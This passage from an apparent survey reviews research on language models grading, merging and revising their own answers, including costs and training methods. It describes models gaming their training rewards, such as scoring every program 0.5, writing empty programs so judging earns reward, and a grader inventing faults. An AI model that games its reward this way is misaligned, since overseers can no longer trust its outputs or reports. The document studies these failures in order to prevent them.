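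With 16 candidates, V1-Infer beat single grading by up to 10 percentage points. The largest gain, for GPT-OSS-20B on HMMT, amounted to three of 30 problems. On CodeContests, a set of 165 programming problems, the same model scored 66.1% with single grading and 73.3% with V1-Infer. These comparisons used the same number of candidates for both methods, but the advantage remained when Singh and colleagues fixed the total number of calls at 64. Qwen3-4B then averaged about 45% on code with V1-Infer's paired grading and 33% with single grading.

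The method also worked on software repairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each of 300 reported faults, then judged them using only the fault description and the changed lines. Returning the first patch fixed 26.3% of the faults, choosing by single grading fixed 28.3%, and choosing by paired grading fixed 33.3%.

Paired grading helps most on problems that a model solves only some of the time. It raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on LiveCodeBench's hard problems from 40.2% for a single attempt to 63.9%, while single-attempt accuracy on easy problems was already 99.3%. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) found a similar pattern with eight candidate answers. Paired self-grading was strongest on harder tests such as HMMT and the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam, while voting remained competitive on AIME, where the models were already accurate.

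### Merging answers

In merging, the model gives no verdict on the candidates. Any judgement takes place as it reads them and writes a new solution. Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, turn this into a loop:

1. The model writes N candidates.
2. A program forms N groups, each containing K candidates chosen at random.
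3. The model reads each group and writes one improved solution, and the N new solutions replace the old ones.
4. After several rounds, the program returns one solution, either at random or by vote.

With N = 16, K = 4 and ten rounds, this method raised Gemini 3 Flash's score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, from 37.8% to 59.3%, using about 160 model calls per puzzle. Venkatraman and colleagues warn that the candidates can become more alike as the model keeps reusing patterns that appear in several of them.

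That loss can remove rare correct answers. If only one of the 16 candidates is right, it appears in four groups on average, alongside three wrong candidates in each, and is absent when the model merges the other groups. Singh and colleagues found that on LiveCodeBench, the chance that at least one candidate was right fell over successive rounds for both GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. On some problems, the candidates converged on a wrong answer.

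Merging could compensate by building right answers out of wrong ones. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found little sign of this in two 4-billion-parameter Qwen models. The models' average accuracy after repeated merging never exceeded their initial pass@4.

*Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026) examined a single merge more closely. Qwen3-4B read four candidates and wrote an answer. In a control condition, it solved the same problem again without seeing any candidates. The table gives percentage accuracy on AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025.

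| Right candidates among the four | Merge | Solve afresh | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 27.7 | 0 |
| One | 67.2 | 43.0 | 15.6 |
| Two or more | 88.7 | 59.7 | 96.0 |

When all four candidates were wrong, merging them still produced some right answers, but fewer than starting again. Without the fresh attempts as a control, those right answers could have been mistaken for evidence that the model was combining useful pieces of failed attempts. Farmanfarmaian also found that giving the model solutions to unrelated problems lowered accuracy by 16 points, so the harm doesn't come only from copying relevant mistakes. The model may do less work of its own after reading candidates. It wrote an average of 1,737 tokens when merging four wrong candidates and 8,310 when solving afresh.

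When only one candidate was right, merging often kept its answer and did far better than voting. Rare correct answers therefore tend to be lost over many rounds, but not always. When two or more candidates were right, voting scored higher and needed no further call, although the difference in scores was too small to be conclusive. The experiment covers one small model and 60 problems, and its candidates stopped at their first stated answer, which removed any later corrections.

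Repeatedly merging candidate answers can become less accurate when the pool of candidates is larger. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, ran Recursive Self-Aggregation with GPT-OSS-20B on LiveCodeBench. Raising the number of candidates from 8 to 128 used about 16 times as much compute and lowered final accuracy by six points. On one problem, 5.8% of the initial 128 responses tried to call an outside tool, which the test did not allow. By the last round, 40% did so, because the model kept copying these attempts from earlier responses.

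### Why more grading stops helping

Recent models still have much to gain from better selection. Buvanesh and colleagues cite results from Terminal-Bench 4, a test of command-line tasks, where pass@5 is 13.0 percentage points higher than pass@1 for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 points higher for Claude Fable 5.1. To find out why self-grading doesn't achieve all of this gain, they studied how often a model ranks a wrong candidate above a right one.

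The model grades two candidates for the same problem, one right and one wrong. The outcome Z is 1 if the wrong candidate scores at least as high as the right one, and 0 otherwise. Z can change from one run to the next because grading involves random sampling. We write p for the probability that Z is 1, meaning that the model misranks the pair.

The average value of Z is p. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Since Z is always 0 or 1, Z² equals Z, and the average of Z² is also p. The variance is therefore

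p − p² = p(1 − p)

Moving p² to the other side gives

p = p² + p(1 − p)

The ideal value of Z is 0, so p is the bias, or how far the average result is from the ideal. The p² term is the squared bias, and the other term is the variance, which measures how inconsistent the ranking is between runs.

| Chance of misranking, p | Squared bias, p² | Variance, p(1 − p) | Share of error due to bias |
|---|---|---|---|
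| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 90% |

At p = 0.5, the ranking is no better than chance, and half of the error is inconsistency. At p = 0.9, the model is fairly consistent but usually wrong. The variance is the same at p = 0.1, where it is usually right, so consistency alone does not show whether a ranking is right.

For a single pair, the split adds no information beyond p. It is useful when averaged over many pairs. If p is 0.5 for every pair, the average error is 0.5, and half of it is variance. If p is 0 for half of the pairs and 1 for the rest, the average error is still 0.5, but all of it is bias, and running the same procedure again would give the same results.

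Averaging more ratings of each candidate reduces the random variation in its score. As the number of ratings grows, p moves towards 0 if the right candidate receives higher ratings on average, but towards 1 if the wrong one does, which makes the ranking worse. The second case resembles voting when the most common answer is wrong.

Suppose there are ten pairs, with p = 0.3 for eight of them and p = 0.9 for the other two. The average error is 0.42, made up of 0.234 squared bias and 0.186 variance. If repeated grading brings p to 0 for the eight pairs and to 1 for the other two, the average error falls to 0.20. This removes all the variance but reduces the squared bias only from 0.234 to 0.20.

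Buvanesh and colleagues found this pattern in experiments with GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B. Each model wrote 128 candidates per problem for HMMT, LiveCodeBench and 100 puzzle games, then graded them repeatedly. To estimate p for each pair, they ran the whole grading procedure 20 times and used the known answers to tell which candidates were right.

Variance kept falling as the number of grading rounds increased, while bias fell at first and then levelled off. Between 10 and 20 rounds, variance dropped by 19% to 28%, but squared bias changed by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66% to 87% of the error, depending on the model and benchmark.

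They then fitted a curve to the variance and extended it to estimate what further grading could achieve. Assuming bias stayed at its level after 20 rounds, it would eventually account for 91% to 99% of the remaining error. These percentages don't show how large that error would be.

Even with the paper's best method, the accuracy of the selected answer levelled off an average of 14.3 percentage points below pass@128 across the six combinations of model and benchmark. As with confidence scores, a single wrong candidate with a very high rating can make the final choice wrong, even when the model ranks most pairs correctly.

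The gap also widened when GPT-OSS-20B used V1-Infer on LiveCodeBench with a larger pool. Going from 8 candidates to 128 raised the accuracy of the selected answers only modestly, and the gap between that accuracy and pass@N grew from about 5 points to 11.

### Grading in random groups

Bias depends on the grading procedure as well as the model. Buvanesh and colleagues give an example from HMMT, a problem that asks for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers that satisfy three equations. The two solutions have products of 576 and 1/576. Of 128 candidates from GPT-OSS-20B, 67 answered 576, usually after assuming without justification that all three numbers were greater than 1. Only 45 gave the right answer, 1/576, so a majority vote picks the wrong one.

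The researchers graded one of the wrong candidates on its own 20 times, and it received the top mark of 10 in 19 of the gradings. They then graded it 20 times alongside three other candidates chosen at random. It received a 1 or a 2 in 17 of these, and its average fell from 9.95 to 2.60. In one of these groups, another candidate answered 1/576, and the model's grading included the point that a positive number can be less than 1.

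Their method, SCORPIO, applies this to the whole pool:

1. A program shuffles the candidates and divides them into groups of four.
2. The model reads each group, compares the solutions and rates every candidate from 1 to 10.
3. The program shuffles the candidates again and repeats the process for several rounds.
4. It averages each candidate's ratings and returns the one with the highest average.

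One round of group grading takes 32 calls for 128 candidates, compared with 128 calls for grading them singly and 64 for grading them in pairs. Each group call contains more text, so the researchers compared total costs in dollars, including the cost of generating the candidates.

On HMMT and the puzzle games, SCORPIO's best accuracy was two to seven points higher than that of V1-Infer or single grading, whichever was stronger. It reached the stronger method's best accuracy at 17% to 41% lower cost. On LiveCodeBench, all three methods had similar best accuracy, though SCORPIO reached it at 18% lower cost with GPT-OSS-20B.

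The saving comes partly from reading four candidates at once and partly from grouping them at random. V1-Infer instead pairs candidates with similar scores, which are harder to tell apart and produce less consistent ratings. To isolate the effect of random grouping, Buvanesh and colleagues ran SCORPIO with groups of two. Variance fell faster with random pairs than with V1-Infer's tournament. Bias was lower with random pairs on HMMT but higher on LiveCodeBench.

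This partly conflicts with the results of Singh and colleagues, whose tournament scored 76.3% on LiveCodeBench while random pairing scored 72.5%, a difference of five problems out of 131. Their test used 16 candidates instead of 128, and SCORPIO averages the ratings directly while V1-Infer converts them into weighted wins. Either difference could affect which pairing works better, and neither team tested all the combinations.

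Larger groups don't always work better. With eight candidates per group, variance fell faster on LiveCodeBench, but bias rose, possibly because the model had too much to compare at once. A group also helps less when all its members make the same mistake. In the HMMT example, the three other candidates in a group include at least one right answer about 73% of the time. If only one of the 128 candidates were right, each wrong candidate would share a group with it in 2.4% of rounds.

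SCORPIO can also guide other procedures. When Buvanesh and colleagues used it to discard half the candidates after each round of merging, accuracy rose with the size of the pool instead of falling. On the problem where tool calls had spread, the calls almost disappeared and accuracy rose from 40% to 87%.

In a search, the researchers kept DeepConf's method of dropping weak traces early but replaced its confidence score with SCORPIO's ratings. The model rated unfinished traces every 2,048 tokens, and a program dropped the lowest-rated quarter. For GPT-OSS-20B on LiveCodeBench, this search was 10 points more accurate than the better of DeepConf and a trained process reward model. On AIME 2024, it was about as accurate as DeepConf, whose confidence scores need no extra model calls.

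None of this removed the bias. Buvanesh and colleagues also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much more capable model, on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with eight candidates per task. Variance again fell while bias levelled off, and the accuracy of the chosen candidate stopped rising about nine points below pass@8. In that test the model compared summaries of its attempts, so some errors may have come from details the summaries left out.

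An operator cannot measure the bias on new questions, because estimating p requires knowing which candidates are right. A candidate whose average rating is high and barely changes between rounds could be right, or it could be a wrong one that the model consistently overrates. The grading prompt for mathematics also instructs the model to rate only the final answer and give no credit for rigour. SCORPIO's results on HMMT therefore measure how well a model picks out right answers, not valid arguments.

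## Studies that charge for every model call

Whether having a model check its own answers is worthwhile depends partly on what computation a study counts. Yang and colleagues list eleven earlier comparisons of test-time methods. Seven used a model as a judge, but only two of those counted the judge's calls toward the same budget as the candidates.

### How the unit changes the ranking

In a hypothetical comparison, one method votes over eight candidate answers, while the other generates four and has the same model read them all and pick one. The question is 200 tokens long, and each answer or verdict is 2,000 tokens. Input tokens cost $0.30 per million and output tokens $1.20 per million.

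| Unit | Vote over eight | Judge reads four |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 8 | 4 |
| Calls | 8 | 5 |
| Tokens written | 16,000 | 10,000 |
| Tokens read and written | 17,600 | 19,000 |
| Price | $0.020 | $0.015 |
| Tokens written one after another | 2,000 | 4,000 |

The vote uses fewer tokens in total, because the judge reads four long answers. It also finishes sooner, because its eight candidates can all run at once, while the judge can't start until its four candidates are finished. The judge does better on every other measure, including price, but the vote would be cheaper if input tokens were priced the same as output tokens.

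At real prices, token counts and dollar costs can differ even more. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the spending of coding agents, which send the growing record of their work back to the model at every step. At low reasoning effort, input that the provider had stored from earlier calls made up 90% of the tokens but only 27% of the cost, while the model's output made up less than 4% of the tokens and 54% of the cost. Halving the output would hardly change the token count but would cut the cost by about a quarter. Relative prices can also change which design is best. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) found that cheaper input favoured larger groups of model runs that share their text, although for one small model a group of one was best at every price.

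Waiting time can grow more slowly than computation. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) timed a 32-billion-parameter imitation of R1 on AIME 2025. On a single processor, the model took 273 seconds to write one candidate, 288 seconds to write four and 1,434 seconds to write 32. Writing four candidates took only 15 seconds longer than writing one, though it needs about four times the computation.

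Counting only the tokens written can leave out all of a model's work. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports savings in the tokens written by a 1.5-billion-parameter solver, while a 7-billion-parameter reward model scores the solver's steps. The reward model writes nothing, so its work isn't counted, even though it does nearly five times as much arithmetic per token read as the solver does per token written.

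Cost studies can also leave out failed calls. An operator still pays for an attempt that runs out of tokens or returns nothing usable, but *The Price of Thinking* (2026) faults an earlier cost study for not recording how each paid attempt ended. Hariri and colleagues recommend declaring a unit of cost and separately reporting any resources that can't be converted to it.

### Splitting a budget between solving and checking

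Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, asked whether a fixed amount of computation is better spent on more candidates for a vote or on checking fewer candidates. Let S be the number of candidates, V the number of written checks per candidate, and λ the length of a check relative to a candidate. If writing one candidate costs one unit, its checks cost λV, so

total computation = S × (1 + λV)

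Singhi and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens for each candidate and 2,048 for each check by their trained checker, so λ = 2. Generating one candidate and checking it 32 times takes 1 + 2 × 32 = 65 units, the same as a vote over 65 unchecked candidates.

The solver was Llama 3.1 8B, and the checker was a copy of it, trained on checks that GPT-4o had written while seeing the correct solutions. On MATH, the checker matched the vote's accuracy with a quarter as many candidates. Once the researchers counted the computation used for checks, the checker needed eight times as much computation as the vote to match it, and 128 times as much to improve on the vote's best result by 3.8%. An untrained checker needed up to 16 times as much computation as the trained one for the same accuracy.

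The reasoning model QwQ-32B followed the same pattern when it checked its own answers to AIME 2025 without extra training. It needed four times as much computation to match voting, and gained 2.5% with 16 times as much. Checking beats voting at large compute budgets because voting stops improving, at around 128 candidates for Llama on MATH. The gains were largest on hard problems. On AIME 2024, checking almost doubled Llama's accuracy compared with voting, using 256 times the computation. This helps explain why the very compute-intensive self-grading that Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi tested could beat voting.

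Singhi and colleagues also estimated how to divide a growing budget C between candidates and checks. The best number of candidates grew in proportion to C^0.57, and the best number of checks per candidate in proportion to C^0.39. With 16 times the budget, the best split would therefore have about 4.9 times as many candidates and about 2.9 times as many checks of each. These multiples are approximate because the formula leaves out the computation needed to read a candidate before checking it and takes λ from the token limits instead of measured lengths.

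Later work supports the advice to vote first when answers are short and the budget is small, but only when checks take a lot of computation. Montgomery and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter network, an outside verifier, to score each candidate without writing anything. For 32 candidates on AIME 2025, scoring added 2% to the computation. One written check of each candidate by Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter checker, took over 50% more computation than writing the candidates. On its own, the small network was less accurate than a plain vote (60.8% against 66.6%), but combining its scores with the vote gave 69.1%. Written checks became the better choice only above a budget slightly larger than the computation needed to write 32 candidates. Grouping checks also reduces computation, and SCORPIO's savings came partly from checking four candidates in one call.

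An operator can also check only some outputs. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) studies a score that takes little compute followed by a checker that takes much more, and proves that the best policy checks a candidate only when its chance of passing justifies the extra compute. *NOVA* (2026) adds that no universal formula can divide a budget between generating and checking, because the best split depends on how well the initial ranking predicts validity. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026), filtering and ranking intermediate steps before checking took 54 calls and gave 51.8% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 64 calls and 45.0% for checking everything.

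When an answer must meet several criteria, Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification*, direct checks towards the candidates that look cheapest to certify. The cost of certifying one criterion grows in proportion to

price of one check ÷ (average score − required score)²

If the required score is 0.7, a candidate that averages 0.8 needs about four times as many checks as one that averages 0.9. Certification shows only that the checker's average score for a candidate is high enough, so a biased checker can still certify a wrong answer.

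### Five cheap models on 350 tasks

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published SELF-POT, a benchmark that counts the dollar cost of every model call, including calls for judging and critique. It has 60 mathematics problems, 100 programming problems, 160 workflows in simulated apps and 30 command-line tasks. The researchers fixed the set of 350 tasks before running any method and excluded every task that a model had seen during development.

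The five low-cost models were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3-Next-80B, GLM-5, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax M2.5. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger and more expensive model, answered each task once as a reference. On mathematics and programming, the cheap models worked in up to four ways:

- They answered once.
- They wrote two candidates and chose by vote in mathematics, or by the task's public examples in programming.
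- They wrote three candidates, then read all three and picked one.
- They critiqued their first answer and revised it if necessary.

The last two methods could use up to four times the output allowance of a single answer. For Flash on mathematics, judging three candidates cost 3.4 times as much as answering once, and revision cost 1.9 times as much.

The accounting has small gaps. Fifteen of the 6,180 scheduled runs never finished, and Yang and colleagues count them as wrong but assign them no cost. The averages also omit attempts that the researchers reran after infrastructure failures.

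### Different choices from identical candidates

On programming problems, the models did worse when they wrote three candidate answers and judged them than when they answered once, solving 376 of 500 problems (100 per model) instead of 419. To find out why, Yang and colleagues reused the saved candidates and changed only the rule for choosing among them.

| Model | Answer once | Own judgement | Own judgement, with fallback | Public examples | Cost per task: judgement | Cost per task: public examples |
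|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99 | 96 | 99 | 99 | $0.077 | $0.039 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 76 | 75 | 76 | 82 | $0.080 | $0.057 |
| GLM-5 | 66 | 55 | 78 | 87 | $0.377 | $0.306 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91 | 69 | 94 | 94 | $0.081 | $0.071 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 87 | 81 | 90 | 91 | $0.169 | $0.117 |
| Total | 419 | 376 | 437 | 453 | | |

In 81 cases the candidates included a correct program but the final submission was wrong, and in 64 of these the run had returned no valid choice. The fallback rule returns the first non-empty candidate whenever judging yields no usable answer. It recovered 61 correct submissions without any further model calls, and changed the average result from 8.6 percentage points worse than answering once to 3.6 points better.

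The public examples are sample inputs with their expected outputs, printed in the problem. A program runs each candidate on them and keeps the one that passes the most, or the earliest if several tie. This rule solved 453 of the 457 problems that had a correct candidate, and it cost 12% to 49% less than judging because it needs no judge calls. The savings don't account for running the candidates, which took about 14 minutes in total.

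The public examples are an outside check, a small test suite that comes with the problem. The result is therefore evidence that even an incomplete outside check can choose better than the model does, although the judge could also run programs on the same examples. It does not support doing without a verifier. Failed calls do not fully explain the advantage. In the 98 cases with both correct and incorrect candidates, the examples led to a correct submission 94 times, and judging with the fallback did so 78 times. Using the judge only to break ties between top-scoring programs gave 452 correct submissions, but at nearly the full cost of judging because ties were common.

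The mathematics problems have no public examples, so there judging is compared with a three-way vote. On 292 identical sets of candidates, judging with the fallback gave 186 correct answers and voting gave 182. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.4 points in favour of voting to 4.1 points in favour of judging, so the experiment doesn't establish which is more accurate. Voting cost 12% to 21% less. For Flash, judging produced two more correct answers over 60 problems and cost an extra $0.032 per problem. Each additional correct answer therefore cost about $0.96, compared with an average of $0.17 per correct answer with voting.

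### When revision pays

As given earlier, revision changes accuracy by (1 − p) × r − p × d, where p is the share of first answers that are right, r is the share of wrong answers repaired and d is the share of right answers spoiled. This equals r − p × (r + d), so revision raises accuracy only if p is below the break-even accuracy, r / (r + d).

The rule can be tested with figures from *Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026), in which Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, checked every first answer and corrected it if the checks failed. On MATH-500, 59.0% of first answers were right. Checking raised this to 75.5%, despite making right answers wrong on 2.2% of the questions, so it must have corrected wrong answers on 75.5 − 59.0 + 2.2 = 18.7% of them. Dividing 18.7 by the 41.0% that were wrong gives r = 46%, and dividing 2.2 by 59.0 gives d = 3.7%. The break-even accuracy is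 0.46 / (0.46 + 0.037), or about 92%, far above the model's 59%.

| Benchmark | First answers right | Wrong answers repaired (r) | Right answers spoiled (d) | Break-even accuracy | Right after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 59.0% | 46% | 3.7% | 92% | 75.5% |
| GSM8K | 93.4% | 19% | 1.3% | 93% | 93.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 76.5% | 7.5% | 7.8% | 49% | 72.3% |

The repair rate depends partly on how well the model finds its mistakes and partly on how many first attempts were cut off. Dip and colleagues limited first attempts to 4,096 tokens, and many of the failed attempts on MATH-500 hit this limit. On GSM8K, checking raised accuracy from 15.8% to 52.6% on the 38 attempts that were cut off, but lowered it from 95.7% to 94.6% on the 1,281 that were complete.

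A longer first attempt can reach about the same accuracy as selective checking with fewer tokens. With a limit of 8,192 tokens and no checking, the model scored 76.0% on MATH-500 and used an average of 5,124 tokens per question. A selective method, which checks an answer only when a small classifier predicts that the check will correct a mistake, scored 76.3% with 7,104 tokens. Compared with checking every answer, the selective method used 27% fewer tokens after the first attempt, but only 13% fewer in total.

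In SELF-POT, revision rarely changed whether a submission was correct. Only Flash and Qwen3-Next could run it, because the other models could not fit a full critique into their context. Across their 320 revision runs on mathematics and programming, two wrong submissions became right and two right ones became wrong. One of the gains replaced an empty answer from a run that had run out of tokens. One of the losses happened because the critique used up its allowance and the system then discarded a correct program.

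### Tasks that cannot be undone

On the app workflows and command-line tasks, the models drafted two or four plans but carried out only one, because they could not undo their actions. In the revision method, the model reviewed its progress after every two steps and continued from that point.

Many of the planning runs ended before the model took any action. With two plans per workflow, GPT-OSS failed to produce a usable plan or choice on 117 of 160 tasks, and MiniMax failed on 159. MiniMax's cost fell from $0.094 to $0.001 per task, a 99% saving, but it solved only one workflow, compared with 19 when it started work right away. These runs measure whether the model could follow the required format, so they can't show whether comparing plans helps.

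Flash did complete the procedure, and solved 82 workflows with two plans and 81 with four, compared with 78 without planning. With two plans, it solved 34 workflows that it had failed without planning, but failed 30 that it had solved, so the small net gain may be chance. Periodic review clearly hurt performance, reducing Flash's total to 55 workflows while raising its cost by about half. Because the reviewed and unreviewed runs were separate attempts, comparing them does not show which reviews misled the agent. The fallback that worked for so many programs cannot be used here, because the earlier state no longer exists.

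### Paying for a stronger model instead

An operator could also spend the money on a better model. Opus 5.5 solved 57 of 60 math problems in a single attempt, at $0.103 per problem. Flash solved 52 with judging, at $0.176, and 50 with voting, at $0.144, so Opus was both cheaper and more accurate. DeepSeek charges roughly half its peak price for Flash off-peak, which would lower the cost of judging to about $0.088 and voting to about $0.072. Both would then be cheaper than Opus but still less accurate.

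Opus also led on the workflows, with 148 of 160 against Flash's best of 82, and on the command-line tasks, with 13 of 30 against 3. On programming, however, Flash solved 99 of 100 problems in one attempt for $0.013 each, half the price of Opus. Opus solved 93, or 99 when the researchers installed a software library that six of its programs needed. None of the extra candidates, judges or revisions improved on Flash's single attempt.

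## Experiments that train a model to check itself

The self-checking methods described so far add model calls for every question. Training can do some of that work in advance, by making the model a better judge of its answers or by teaching it to produce on its first attempt the answers it would otherwise reach only after checking. Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem several times and a program gives each attempt a score, called a reward. Training then makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

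The methods differ most in where the correctness signal comes from. Some take it from a test suite, an answer key or a human expert, so they still need an outside verifier, but during training rather than when the model answers. Others use the model's own votes, confidence or verdicts, and when those signals favour a wrong answer, training has no direct way to correct it.

### Judging programs, with tests supplying the reward

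Singh and colleagues, who designed the V1-Infer tournament, also trained a model to make the comparisons that the tournament needs. Their method, V1-PairRL, teaches Qwen3-4B to write programs and to judge pairs of its own programs at the same time. The training set has about 24,000 programming problems with test suites. A program earns a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. When judging, the model gives each program a score v between 0 and 1. The tests supply the true value y, which is 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one. Each score then earns

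1 − |v − y| if v is within 0.2 of y, and 0 otherwise

The reward for a comparison is the average over the two programs. Scoring a correct program 0.9 and an incorrect one 0.1 earns 0.9.

Without the 0.2 limit, the model learns to give every program a score of 0.5, which always earns half the maximum. Singh and colleagues also describe how, if training includes pairs in which both programs are wrong, the model can start writing empty programs, which are easy to judge as wrong and so earn the reward for judging. They therefore use only pairs with at least one correct program. A sound outside signal about each program was not enough to prevent either problem.

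The paper's headline result is a 7–9% gain from using the trained model to choose among its own candidates. The trained model beat one trained to grade programs one at a time by 6.5 to 7.3 percentage points on three benchmarks. When both models used V1-Infer, its advantage over a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was smaller, at 3.6 points on one set of LiveCodeBench problems.

Learning to judge also improved the model's first attempts by almost 3 points on LiveCodeBench and 8.7 on CodeContests, even though the model wrote programs in only half of its training attempts.

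### Judging proofs, with experts supplying the first scores

Running tests cannot check a proof written in ordinary language, so Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, started from human judgement. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had an existing model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a proof with minor errors 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. The researchers then trained a grader model to predict these scores, with a reward of 1 minus the difference between its score and the expert's.

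This reward left a loophole, because the grader could give a flawed proof the right low score while describing a fault that wasn't there. The experts therefore also scored the grader's written analyses, and the researchers trained a second checker to judge whether the reported faults were real. Including this checker's score in the grader's reward raised the average quality score of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grader's proof scores stayed as accurate as before. Those quality scores came from the second checker, so they are not independent evidence that the analyses improved.

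The researchers then trained a model to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. Without this training, the model tended to call its proofs correct even when the grader easily found faults. For output in the right format, the reward is

0.76 × grader's score for the proof + 0.24 × accuracy of the model's own score × quality of its assessment

Accuracy is 1 minus the difference between the model's own score and the grader's. The table gives the reward if the assessment gets full marks for quality.

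| Grader's score for the proof | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

A model always earns a higher reward for reporting a fault in its proof than for saying there is none, but a correct proof earns the highest reward. "Honest" here means agreeing with the grader, so a model that overlooks a fault the grader also missed earns the full reward.

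As the model improved, people found its proofs harder to label, and an automated procedure replaced the experts in the last two rounds of training. The grader analysed each proof many times, and the second checker reviewed every analysis that reported a fault. A proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or a 1 if no analysis found a real fault. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgement. However, a proof would still score 1 if every analysis missed its fault, so the quality of the labels depends on the grader's ability to find new kinds of error.

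The finished model both wrote and checked proofs, with no outside verifier. On the hardest problems it started with 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times, which comes to 4,096 analyses before any revision. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Human experts graded the results:

- At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved five of six problems.
- At China's 2024 olympiad, it solved four of six and part of a fifth.
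- On the 2024 Putnam, a North American competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120. The best human score was 90.

For every problem the model fully solved, it had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and on the others it usually identified real faults in its own work. Because people graded the final proofs, these results are better evidence about valid reasoning than results from a benchmark that checks only final answers. The competition scores do not separate the effect of checking from the effect of making so many attempts.

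### Learning when to stop revising

Chen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *SVR*, trained Qwen3.5-2B to check its answer and either keep it or try again. At each turn, the model writes a solution, a verdict on it and a confidence between 0 and 1. It stops if the verdict is "Correct" and the confidence is at least 0.85. Otherwise it revises, for up to ten turns.

The paper calls the method "oracle-free" because the model sees no outside verdict while revising. The training reward, however, relies on known correct answers at every turn. With c as the confidence and y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, part of the reward is

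1 − (c − y)²

One part of the reward is 0.99 for a confidence of 0.9 if the answer is right, and 0.19 if it is wrong. Other parts reward the model for solving the problem and for recognising wrong answers, and penalise it for confidently approving wrong answers.

On seven mathematics benchmarks, SVR averaged 56.3% accuracy in 2.99 turns. A vote over ten answers from a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored 56.4% but used twice as many tokens. A vote over five answers used about as many tokens as SVR and scored 52.9%.

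Most of the benefit came from stopping when the model had a right answer. When the researchers made the same trained model stop at a fixed turn on every question, its average accuracy never exceeded 45.0%. On GSM8K, a right answer appeared within ten turns on 92.5% of problems, but only 73.6% of the answers at turn ten were right.

The model's verdicts were still unreliable. It stopped early on 86.3% of questions, and its answer was wrong in roughly a third of those cases (29.9% of all questions). A stricter threshold did not help, perhaps because further revision can also make right answers wrong. The threshold of 0.85 gave the highest average accuracy on these same benchmarks, so the results may slightly overstate the model's accuracy.

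### Training on answers that pass the model's own checks

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, removed the answer key from the training data. They gave Qwen3 models questions without answers, including about 53,000 in mathematics, and trained them as follows:

1. The model writes eight candidates for each question.
2. It puts each candidate through three checks. In the first, it guesses the question from the solution and judges whether the guess matches the original. The second looks for errors of fact and logic, and the third asks whether the answer is correct.
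3. It repeats every check five times, and a program keeps only candidates that pass every time.
4. The model trains on the surviving solutions by imitation.

The abstract reports gains for Qwen3-4B of 16.7 points in mathematics, 11.1 in science and 8.3 in coding, but each figure is the sum of the gains on two benchmarks. The average gains per benchmark are 8.4, 5.6 and 4.2 points.

Filtering solutions with only one kind of check, for whether the solution was correct, reduced the average gain in mathematics from 8.4 points to 4.9. In coding, training on unfiltered solutions made the model worse than it had been.

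Lee and Liang also applied the same checks when the model answered, without training it. This takes up to eight calls to write candidate answers and 160 to check them. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model and benchmark | Original model, 1 call | Trained model, 1 call | Original model with checks, up to 168 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, AIME 2026 | 9.7 | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, HMMT | 6.7 | 10.0 | 9.3 |
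| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2026 | 59.3 | 69.3 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, HMMT | 39.3 | 46.0 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2026 | 62.0 | 64.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, HMMT | 42.3 | 48.7 | 47.0 |

Training gave higher accuracy in five of the six comparisons, but mostly by less than two points, so the main difference is in computation. Preparing the mathematics data could take up to 168 model calls for each of 53,000 questions, or about nine million in total. Leaving out the computation for training itself, the calls saved by using the trained model would make up for this after it had answered roughly as many questions as the training set contains.

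Lee and Liang still used benchmarks with answer keys to choose which version of each trained model to keep. They also ran the procedure only once, so their results don't show what happens when a model trains repeatedly on its own approval.

### Rewarding agreement or certainty

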